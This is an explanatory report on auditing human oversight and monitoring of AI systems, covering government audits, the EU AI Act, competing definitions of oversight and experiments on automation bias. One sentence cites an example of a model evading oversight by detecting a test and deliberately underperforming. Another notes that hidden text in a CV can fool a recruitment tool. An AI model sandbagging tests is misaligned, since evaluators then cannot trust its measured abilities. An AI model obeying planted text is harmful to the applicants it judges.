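GAO's evidence on AI oversight at the Pentagon came partly from a survey, reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten components each answered questions about one use of AI. Seven expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment, and four said they hadn't identified operational risks. GAO cautioned that these ten uses can't show how common such problems are across the department, which had reported 378 uses by February 2026.

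Nine components had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies, but these are committees or offices that supervise programmes, so the finding doesn't show whether anyone has time to reject a wrong output from automatic target recognition, one of the uses GAO examined. The department's central structures were weak. The council that discusses responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, also reports. GAO recommended defining the council's role and how often it should meet, and addressing the staffing problem.

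In all three audits, missing monitoring was easier to establish than poor human oversight. An auditor can ask for the monitoring reports and find that there aren't any. Showing that overseers miss errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which usually means testing the system or re-examining cases. ANAO acknowledges this limit and plans to concentrate on governance while it builds the skills to test how AI tools work in practice.

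### What each kind of evidence can prove

An organisation preparing for an audit will usually gather the documents below. Each supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

| Evidence | Duty | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role descriptions | Accountability, oversight | Who has authority on paper | Whether managers let them use it |
| Training records | Oversight | Who attended, when, and what the course covered | Whether they can recognise a wrong output |
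| Workload assessments | Oversight | How much time each reviewer has | How they use it |
| Override logs | Oversight | Who changed which outputs, and how often | Whether the changes were right, or took effect |
| Tests of the stop function | Oversight | That the system halted safely on that day, and how fast | Whether anyone would stop it in time |
| Results from planted errors | Oversight | What share of known errors staff caught | How they perform when they don't expect a test |
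| Drift reports | Monitoring | That someone measured a change and compared it with a limit | Whether the limit was sensible |
| Logs of corrective action | Monitoring, accountability | What the organisation changed, and when | Whether it noticed every problem |
| Appeal decisions | All three | Errors that the organisation's own staff missed | Errors that nobody appealed |

The best audits combine several of these. To find the fault that cancels overrides overnight, an auditor could pick 60 overrides at random from the log and trace each one to the letter the applicant received. If one override in 20 failed to take effect, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of including no failures. So 60 correct letters would be fairly good evidence that failures are rarer than one in 20, but very weak evidence that they are rarer than one in 1,000, since a sample that size would usually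 miss a fault that rare.

Tracing letters takes more work than collecting training certificates, and lists of compliance methods don't always encourage it. Buscemi and colleagues broke the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and matched them to verification methods. They classified each method as either a control, which checks processes, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. The seven methods they listed for human agency and oversight are all controls. They include confirming that an operator can take over at any time, checking that supervisors can intervene, and keeping logs that reveal tampering.

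They also classify all five accountability methods as controls, including charts that assign responsibility for each stage of a system's life. This is reasonable because a chart is the natural evidence of who is responsible. For monitoring, they classify writing a post-market monitoring plan as a control, but detecting drift and continuously looking for anomalies as tests.

Buscemi and colleagues classify every oversight method as a control, which seems too modest because testers could assess most of the abilities listed in Article 14. They can time how long an operator needs to take over, and the forced-error exercise in AESIA's guide measures whether staff notice wrong outputs. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive, and they describe controls and tests as complementary. But a provider that relied only on this list to assess conformity could document its human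 oversight thoroughly without measuring how well it works.

### When a complete log isn't enough

Logs appear in almost every audit guide, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep them. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can be complete and protected against tampering and still fail to show that a human could have intervened. His argument covers yes-or-no questions about specific events. To answer one, he says, a record needs two features:

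- **Typing** labels each event with the legal category it belongs to. For example, a log may show that a message left the company, but an auditor who wants to know whether protected data left also needs a label for the message's contents.
- **A relation** connects the events in the way the question requires. To establish that a human could intervene, the record has to connect the decision to a person who had authority at that moment and enough time to use it.

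Suppose the bank's log reads "14:02, refusal issued, action permitted, officer 12 on duty". This entry could be accurate even if officer 12's permission to overrule scores had expired that morning, or if the refusal had reached the applicant one second after it reached the officer's screen. If the log also recorded that the permission was valid until 17:00 and that the officer saw the proposed refusal at 13:50, an auditor could work out that the officer had 12 minutes to stop it.

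The problem is harder with AI agents. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent can read confidential documents about a deal, and another can send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own. The breach occurs only if information from the documents ends up in a message. A list of permitted actions can't show that, so the record has to trace where the message's contents came from.

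Janssen acknowledges that his criterion may be trivial if logs in use already contain the labels and connections it requires. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first panel uses a plain log, the second a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a record with both features. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. He reports no results yet. He claims only that the two features are necessary, so a record with both could still be false.

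Auditors can look beyond a single log. They could use the bank's personnel records to check officer 12's authority, and its mail system to check how much time the officer had. This works if those records have a history, because a list that shows only today's permissions can't establish who could overrule a score last March. ANAO found a related gap at the tax office, which kept old versions of its models' code but hadn't documented why it gave certain criteria their weights. The office might therefore be able to reproduce a result but not explain it.

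A bank can easily record who had the authority to overrule each decision, when that person first saw it, and when it took effect. The AI Act doesn't list these fields for credit-scoring systems, but without them the bank may struggle to prove that its officers had a real opportunity to intervene.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Outside audits of frontier developers have so far been mostly voluntary. In Illinois, SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

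How much these audits reveal will depend heavily on their criteria. If auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, they can find violations but will have little to say about whether the framework was too weak. GAO faced a similar limit at the Pentagon, where it compared practice with the department's own guidance. That guidance changed in January 2026, when a new strategy put more emphasis on speed.

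Access to evidence will matter just as much. No one approves each output of a frontier model, so auditors will have no override log to sample. They could instead ask who was able to halt a model's internal use on a given date, and plant known violations to see how many the developer's monitoring software catches. They would learn much less from a developer that provided only its policies and an organisation chart.

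## Are oversight and monitoring one duty or two?

Oversight and monitoring are usually two duties that overlap. Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, but the deployer and the provider also have separate monitoring duties, which they can't meet just by appointing an overseer. Other official texts divide the two differently, and researchers who have tried to clarify the terms disagree with the Act and with one another.

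Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that reads job applications and recommends which to reject. A recruiter who sees that the tool has marked down an applicant for a two-year career break, and interviews her anyway, is exercising oversight. An analyst who finds that the tool recommends rejecting far more women than men is monitoring. But the recruiter had to watch the tool to correct it, and the analyst's finding helps nobody until someone acts on it, so it isn't obvious that watching and acting should be separate duties.

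### Four arrangements in official texts

Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act makes monitoring part of oversight, because overseers must be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), goes further and uses "human oversight" to mean "human control and monitoring of AI systems", so both the recruiter and the analyst would be exercising oversight. National standards bodies had 12 weeks from 24 November 2025 to vote on the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

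The draft extends ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification that covers how people can observe a system's state, the burden of transferring control, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. At the supermarket chain, part of that burden could be reading 300 half-sorted applications by hand after recruiters stop the tool. The international draft is for organisations of all types, so both the chain and the vendor could use it, but unlike a European harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

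The US standards agency NIST does roughly the reverse of Article 14. Its outcome Manage 4.1 puts "appeal and override" inside the plan for monitoring a system after release. If the chain's data team writes that plan and the recruiters never read it, the recruiters may not know that they are allowed to overrule the tool.

A third group of texts treats oversight and monitoring as separate, parallel duties. The AI Act as a whole does this, with human oversight in Article 14 and post-market monitoring in Article 72. The White House memorandum M-25-21 lists ongoing monitoring and human oversight as separate minimum practices for federal agencies, and the US Government Accountability Office's audit framework puts them under separate principles. Parallel duties are the easiest to audit, since each needs its own evidence. They still overlap a little, because the memorandum's monitoring practice includes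 periodic review by people, which another drafter might have called oversight.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) ranks oversight above monitoring by assigning oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive. However, its glossary describes a board's supervisory function as "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making", so the board does both. The glossary also gives an example of a model "evading oversight" by detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Oversight there means testing the model, which is closer to what the Code elsewhere calls evaluation than to a board committee's work.

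### Control beforehand, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that much of the confusion comes from using "oversight" for two different things, one of which should be called "control". Control is operational, happens before or while a system acts, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or consists of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. The paper calls the two together "supervision".

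At the chain, control would include a recruiter's approval before each rejection goes out and a software rule that stops the tool from counting career breaks. Oversight would include a rejected candidate's appeal and a review of last month's rejections.

The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) doesn't fit this scheme, because the Act includes it among the abilities of a human overseer, while Manheim and Homewood list shutdown procedures as a form of human control. Point (d) would cover both control and oversight. A recruiter who overrides a rejection before the candidate hears about it is exercising control, while one who reverses it a week later is exercising what they call remedial oversight.

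Legislators can define their terms as they like, but a company that uses the research vocabulary instead of the Act's runs a practical risk. If it files its documentation of the stop button under "control" and an examiner asks for its evidence on human oversight, it might hand over a folder that omits an ability the Act requires.

Manheim and Homewood's more valuable point is that oversight can prevent a failure only if someone also has control. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, may reveal before launch that hidden text in a CV can fool the tool, but somebody still has to block the trick. Similarly, if an alert about strange outputs reaches someone who can't stop the tool, it only records the failure.

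But timing doesn't reliably separate their categories. They class red-teaming as oversight even when it happens before deployment, because it isn't part of running the system. Their "active oversight" also includes people who watch a system in real time and intervene. A recruiter who halts the tool halfway through a batch could therefore fall into either category.

Manheim and Homewood accept that some cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, an inspector rejects faulty products from an automated production line. The inspector oversees the system from outside if "the system" means the machines, but is a human in the loop if it means the whole line. They leave the choice to management and ask it to document the supervision clearly either way, because the choice can affect how people run the line. That is sensible advice for a factory, but it couldn't work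 as a legal test, because the chain could then decide whether its recruiters are overseers by changing where it draws the boundary.

### Boards that watch from a distance

Manheim and Homewood draw on a 2017 study of company boards, Cullen and Brennan's *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, which bases its definitions on 25 in-depth interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds. These boards are unusual because a financial firm creates the fund, chooses its directors and typically manages its investments, and the fund itself normally has no employees. The directors are legally responsible for work that they can't watch and mostly can't direct. None of those interviewed described their role as control, and one said that it was oversight and "cannot be control".

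Cullen and Brennan separate the terms by asking how closely someone can observe the work and whether they can act on what they see.

| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct observation** | Monitoring | Control |
| **Indirect observation** | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

Shareholders are in the last cell because they see little of the fund's daily work but can withdraw their money. Oversight is the weakest of the four positions because the overseer depends on what others report and can get results only through someone else.

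That is almost the opposite of Article 14, which requires that an overseer be able to stop the system personally. It is also narrower than Manheim and Homewood's summary, in which oversight may or may not lead to an intervention. Their looser version allows for appeals and corrected decisions, which Cullen and Brennan would probably call control.

The interviews cover one industry, which Cullen and Brennan chose as an extreme case, so the findings may not transfer to an AI developer. An ordinary board can dismiss the chief executive, and a risk committee that can block a model's release has far more power than a fund director. Cullen and Brennan do expect similar limits on the boards of subsidiaries and state-owned entities, where a powerful owner makes the real decisions. They found that directors blurred oversight with monitoring but not with control, which suggests that the most important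 distinction in practice is whether someone has the power to act.

Their main warning is that investors and regulators may expect more of a board than it can do, and so neglect their own checks. This applies well to AI. Suppose the chain's board receives one page on the recruitment tool each quarter from the head of human resources, who copied the figures from the vendor. The directors would have no independent way of knowing whether the tool works.

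### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, start from cause and effect instead. Building on the distinction Laux drew in 2023, they call a human in the loop a "gate", because the process can't produce a decision without them. A human on the loop is a "switch", because the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result.

One way to tell a gate from a switch is to imagine that the recruiter goes on holiday and nobody fills in. The recruiter was a gate if the rejections pile up unsent, and a switch if they go out as usual. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, although an older and influential scale of automation treats it as one small step, from a computer that acts if a human approves (level 5) to one that gives the human limited time to veto (level 6). Baum and Laux seem right, because an inattentive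 human blocks the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

Switches can operate at different times:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. If the chain holds all rejections until Friday, someone who checks the batch on Thursday still counts.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews past operation, for example in a weekly audit, and changes how the system behaves in future.
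- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing the results. Baum and Laux think this may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to check each step.

In their account, legal human oversight requires more than a switch. The overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

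Monitoring is a necessary part of oversight but not the whole of it. An analyst who can only chart a tool's results does not oversee it, and neither does a recruiter who is allowed to overrule the tool but has no way of noticing when it goes wrong.

On this account, being a gate doesn't make someone an overseer. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection is necessary to the process but may protect nobody. Baum and Laux therefore think a well-run switch under Article 14 could protect people better than the gate that the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation seems to call for. The contrast is weaker in practice, because a token reviewer already doesn't count under the data protection authorities' guidelines.

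### The two-person check is a gate

Article 14(5) is a difficult case for this theory. A football club that uses face recognition at its entrances can't act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The two reviewers are gates under Baum and Laux's rule for mandatory sign-offs, but the article that requires their check is called "Human oversight".

The Act treats at least one gate as oversight. In the text published by the European Commission, paragraph 5 imposes the check through "the measures referred to in paragraph 3", which paragraph 3 calls "oversight measures". The words "in addition" in paragraph 5 therefore don't make the check an extra safeguard outside oversight. The Spanish supervisor, AESIA, also treats a gate as oversight when it recommends that a person validate each high-risk action before it takes effect.

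Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to define the Act's own terms, so this doesn't refute them, but it does limit how a company can use their scheme. The chain can use the scheme to ask whether a recruiter's sign-off achieves anything, but shouldn't tell an authority that sign-offs fall outside Article 14.

### When one person has both roles

Gate and switch are distinct roles, but the same person often fills both. The recruiter who has to approve each rejection is usually also expected to notice when the tool starts to misread CVs. Baum and Laux compare this to a driver in a self-driving car, who has to choose the destination (a gate) and can take over the steering (a switch).

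Giving one recruiter both duties creates conflicts. A recruiter who approves the tool's outputs is part of the process and has reasons to keep it moving, such as a manager who wants 100 applications cleared by lunch. Approving outputs all day also encourages automation bias. But it keeps the recruiter familiar with the tool, and someone who only watches a dashboard may lack that familiarity.

A subtler problem is that people can come to judge cases the way the system does. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. After long use, the clinician's idea of a dangerous case comes partly from the system, even when the clinician overrides it. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A recruiter who has spent two years reading applications in the tool's order, with its highlighting,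 might fail that test. The recruiter would still catch glaring mistakes, but might have come to see career breaks as a warning sign, as the tool does.

The paper proposes two remedies, neither of which removes the tension entirely. One is to divide oversight among different people: the recruiter handles individual cases, someone independent reviews overall patterns, and someone else checks legal compliance. The other is to design the system to reveal disagreement. For example, a colleague could rate every twentieth application without seeing the tool's proposal, and the screen could show the recruiter where the two ratings differ. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test either remedy. The first does show why monitoring matters to oversight, because the analyst's weekly figures can reveal a bias that the recruiter has come to share.

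### Six activities around one recruitment tool

The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the chain would have a deployer's duties for a newly released tool and the vendor would have a provider's. The table applies the Act and the three research schemes to six things the two companies might do. Some entries are judgement calls, particularly those for Cullen and Brennan, who wrote about people supervising people.

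| Activity | EU AI Act | Cullen and Brennan | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign-off:** a recruiter approves each rejection before it goes out | Human oversight (Article 14) | Control | Control | Gate, which isn't oversight by itself |
| **Reversal:** a senior recruiter withdraws a rejection after the candidate complains | Human oversight (Article 14(4)(d)) | Control | Remedial oversight | Switch, though a late one |
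| **Weekly selection rates:** an analyst compares the results for men and women | Deployer's monitoring (Article 26(5)) | Monitoring | Oversight after the event | Asynchronous switch, if the analyst can get the tool changed |
| **Drift alerts:** the vendor's software warns that applications no longer resemble the training data | Provider's post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Monitoring | Passive, preventive oversight | Depends on whether the recipient can intervene |
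| **Board report:** directors read a quarterly summary | No specific duty for the chain | Oversight | Governance-level oversight | Usually neither gate nor switch |
| **External log sample:** an outside auditor examines 200 past decisions | No general duty to commission one | Oversight | External oversight | Neither, if the auditor can't intervene |

Five of the six activities count as oversight under Manheim and Homewood's scheme and two count as human oversight under the Act, but only the reversal counts under both. A company could therefore advertise "five forms of AI oversight" and be right by one respectable definition, even though only one of the five clearly counts under Article 14.

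The reversal also exposes a gap in Baum and Laux's scheme. A synchronous switch acts before a decision takes effect, and an asynchronous one improves future decisions. Withdrawing a rejection that the candidate has already received does neither, because it repairs a past decision. Even if the process included a period for complaints, so that the rejection wasn't final until the period ended, the former nurse might have taken another job by then. The Act covers this case because it includes the power to "reverse" an output.

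The Act's labels are the safest for a compliance file because an authority will use them. Once each row is labelled, the best question to ask about it is Baum and Laux's, whether a person could have changed the outcome.

### One record, two duties

The same record can be evidence for both duties without satisfying both. Suppose that in March the chain rejects 1,600 of its 2,000 applicants, 40 of them complain, and senior recruiters reverse 10 of the rejections. The log of reversals is good evidence that staff can reverse the tool's outputs. It also belongs in the monitoring data, but it is a poor measure of the tool's error rate. There were 10 wrong rejections if all the others were right, but 400 if applicants who didn't complain were wrongly rejected as often as those who did. To estimate the actual number, the analyst would need someone to reread a random sample of the rejections.

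The weekly selection rates, by contrast, are good evidence of monitoring. They could also help overseers detect anomalies, which is one aim of Article 14(4)(a). But if the analyst sends them only to the head of human resources, they don't help the recruiters who are supposed to oversee the tool.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation, which shows how the duties depend on each other. If recruiters reread half of all rejections, notice 40% of the wrong ones they read, and reverse 90% of those, they correct 18% of all wrong rejections (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9), assuming the half they reread is typical. Rereading every rejection would double that to 36%, if the recruiters stayed equally attentive. The result would be zero if monitoring were perfect but nobody could reverse a decision, or if every recruiter had full authority but none ever noticed a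 mistake.

### When each side thinks the other is watching

The most serious gaps are likely to be between companies. Suppose the vendor updates the tool in May, and the new version penalises career breaks more heavily. The applications haven't changed, so the drift alerts, which compare applications with the training data, don't go off. The vendor can't compare results for men and women because the chain doesn't send it the applicants' sex. The chain could, but its head of human resources cancelled the weekly figures in April after reading in the contract that the vendor provides "continuous monitoring".

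Both companies have evidence of monitoring, but neither is measuring selection rates, where the problem occurred. The AI Act doesn't allow either to rely on the other, because Article 26(5) and Article 72 impose separate duties on the chain as deployer and the vendor as provider. But the deployer monitors on the basis of the provider's instructions, so if those never mentioned selection rates, the chain would have an excuse for not measuring them, and the vendor would have to explain the omission.

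A similar gap can exist within the chain. The drift alerts might go to a mailbox in the IT department, while the only people authorised to stop the tool work in recruitment and don't know about the alerts. An auditor who checked the two duties separately could find that the alerts and the stop button both work, but miss that the alerts don't reach anyone who can use the button.

Manheim and Homewood's template would help. For each method of supervision, an organisation records its name, timing and type, the risks it addresses, what humans do, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail, and when someone will review it. The template would suit a purchased tool better if it also recorded which company receives the result and who there can act on it. If the chain and the vendor filled it in together, starting from the risks, they would probably notice that no method covered a change in selection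 rates after an update.

They would need to repeat the exercise whenever the chain used the tool differently. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan depends on someone on board being able to take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the owner uses the car to send children to school alone. If the chain began using its recruitment tool to choose which shop staff to lay off, the recruiters who used to catch its mistakes might not be involved.

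## Does oversight that meets the rules catch errors?

Oversight that meets the rules catches some errors but can miss others. In recent experiments, bad recommendations from AI systems influenced doctors, bankers and recruiters who were free to reject them, even after training or an explicit warning. These experiments show how people perform in roughly the position the EU AI Act describes, but they can't show how well companies that comply will do, because the Act's human oversight duties don't apply yet.

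### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they meet the four conditions that the EDPS later borrowed:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what happens. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that nobody acts on.
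- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the case, the system and the possible interventions to tell when to act and how. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to prevent the harm.

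Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. This explains why it seems unfair to blame a loan officer who had two minutes per file and a screen that showed the wrong income. People in that position seem to feel less in control themselves. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

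The AI Act covers causal power in the most detail, through the abilities to override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system, and it covers much of epistemic access. It requires little on self-control beyond awareness of automation bias and unspecified "support", and it doesn't address intentions. A bank could therefore give its officers a working override, a clear explanation of each score and a training course, and still pay them by the file, which gives them a reason to rush. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer.

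### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong. Loan officers review all of them, catch half of the errors, and wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions. They fix 150 mistakes and make 194 new ones, so the bank ends up with 344 wrong decisions instead of 300.

These officers leave 98% of correct decisions alone. But correct decisions are so much more common than errors that false alarms can still outnumber the errors officers catch, even if they catch a fairly high share of them.

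Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse error detection using signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability to recognise errors (sensitivity, written d′) from their general readiness to object (the criterion). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound outputs look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them.

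Sensitivity (d′) is the catch rate's position on a normal curve minus the false alarm rate's position. For the officers above, a catch rate of 50% corresponds to 0 and a false alarm rate of 2% to −2.05, so d′ is 2.05. The table shows what would happen if the bank changed either quantity.

| Officers | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Total overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
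| As described (d′ = 2.05) | 150 | 194 | 344 | 344 |
| More suspicious, same sensitivity | 210 | 612 | 822 | 702 |
| Less suspicious, same sensitivity | 90 | 48 | 138 | 258 |
| Better informed (d′ = 3) | 210 | 65 | 275 | 155 |

If the bank only told its officers to be more critical, they would catch 60 more errors but end up with about twice as many wrong decisions. If it put the tax return next to the score to make wrong scores easier to recognise, the officers could catch the same 210 errors with far fewer false alarms. A warning about automation bias could easily have the same effect as telling officers to be more critical, because it gives them a reason to doubt the scores but doesn't help them see which ones are wrong.

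The override rate can't distinguish good officers from bad ones. The officers in the first row overrode 344 decisions, or 3.4%. (The number of wrong decisions left is also 344, but only because they caught exactly half of the errors.) Officers at another bank who caught 270 errors and reversed 74 correct decisions would have the same override rate, but would leave only 104 decisions wrong. At a third bank, officers who caught 30 errors and reversed 314 correct decisions would also have the same rate, but would leave 584 wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

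Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally harmful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose all 300 original errors were wrongful refusals, the 194 new mistakes were loans to people who couldn't repay, and a wrongful refusal did ten times as much harm as a bad loan. If each bad loan counts as one unit of harm, the officers would have reduced the harm from 3,000 units to 1,694, even though they increased the number of mistakes. A bank has to decide which mistakes matter most before it can claim that its oversight works.

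### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest of these experiments on professionals. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, as a stand-in for a loan.

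The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system's advice and 477 had the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the group using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

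The warning didn't protect the applicants. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair system removed this bias but did not reduce nationality bias. The generic system led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

But these professionals often overrode the system, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more than the people who received none. An auditor who saw only their override rate might have taken it as a sign of good independent judgment.

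The experiment was less like real lending than the participants' job titles suggest. They saw only six characteristics per applicant and couldn't open a file or call anyone, so they had little chance to find anything the system had missed. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on a warning. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

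### Does expertise or training help?

Expertise reduces the errors people make when AI suggestions are wrong, but many remain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

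More recent trials have tested doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

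Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helped. It does show that 20 hours wasn't enough, although the doctors didn't have to look at the advice. Auditors commonly accept a training certificate as evidence of competent oversight, and such a certificate would have been accurate for every doctor in the trial.

Planted errors also make these trials unlike ordinary work. Radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases, and the physicians saw one in half of theirs. If a real system errs in 3% of cases, its overseers may become less watchful and do worse than the participants did. But colleagues, patients and later test results could help correct their mistakes.

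Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who judged unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little reason to take care. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks from their own field. Three other studies with realistic tasks and experts found only weak evidence of bias. The sample is small, but it suggests that laboratory studies with untrained participants may exaggerate the problem for professionals, although the physicians' trial shows that automation bias still occurs among them.

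### Which changes to the work help

A simple way to improve oversight is to make correcting the system as easy as agreeing with it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If a bank officer has to write three paragraphs to overrule a score but can accept it with one click, the bank is discouraging corrections, even if it wants the paragraphs for its audit file.

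Better cues can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomised trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could range from slight to large.

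The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from the effect of the light. The light seems more promising because it flags particular cases, which could raise sensitivity. But it works only if the other models detect the mistake. If they all misclassify the same unusual symptom, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which might be worse than no light.

Explaining a system's output is another popular remedy with a mixed record. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. This matters for Article 14, which relies on overseers being able to interpret outputs. An explanation helps if the officer can check it against the file, but it may do harm if it only makes the score seem well reasoned.

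Another approach is to withhold advice when the system is uncertain. A study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that this reduced harm overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the condition.

### The older reviews and what followed

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that the policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that people could oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

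*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to companies that use "human in the loop" as a reassuring label, much as polluters use green slogans. It also summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combining the two tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the people, and to improve it otherwise.

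That last result is awkward for oversight rules, because a bank usually buys a scoring system that it expects to outperform its staff. As systems improve, reviewers will have fewer errors to fix and will be more likely to overturn correct decisions when they intervene. But the comparison is a demanding test of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can work: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the pair outperforms either alone. A person who takes over during a breakdown can prevent serious harm without raising average accuracy.

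*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 physicians, also from 2024, that fits the pattern. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently set aside a good deal of useful advice.

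Judges also override algorithms often, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts. A study of 62 judges suggests that the better ones may be good at picking relevant signals from information the algorithm doesn't have, as advocates of oversight hope. The review also reports longer sentences for Black convicts, a sign that bias may drive some of the overrides.

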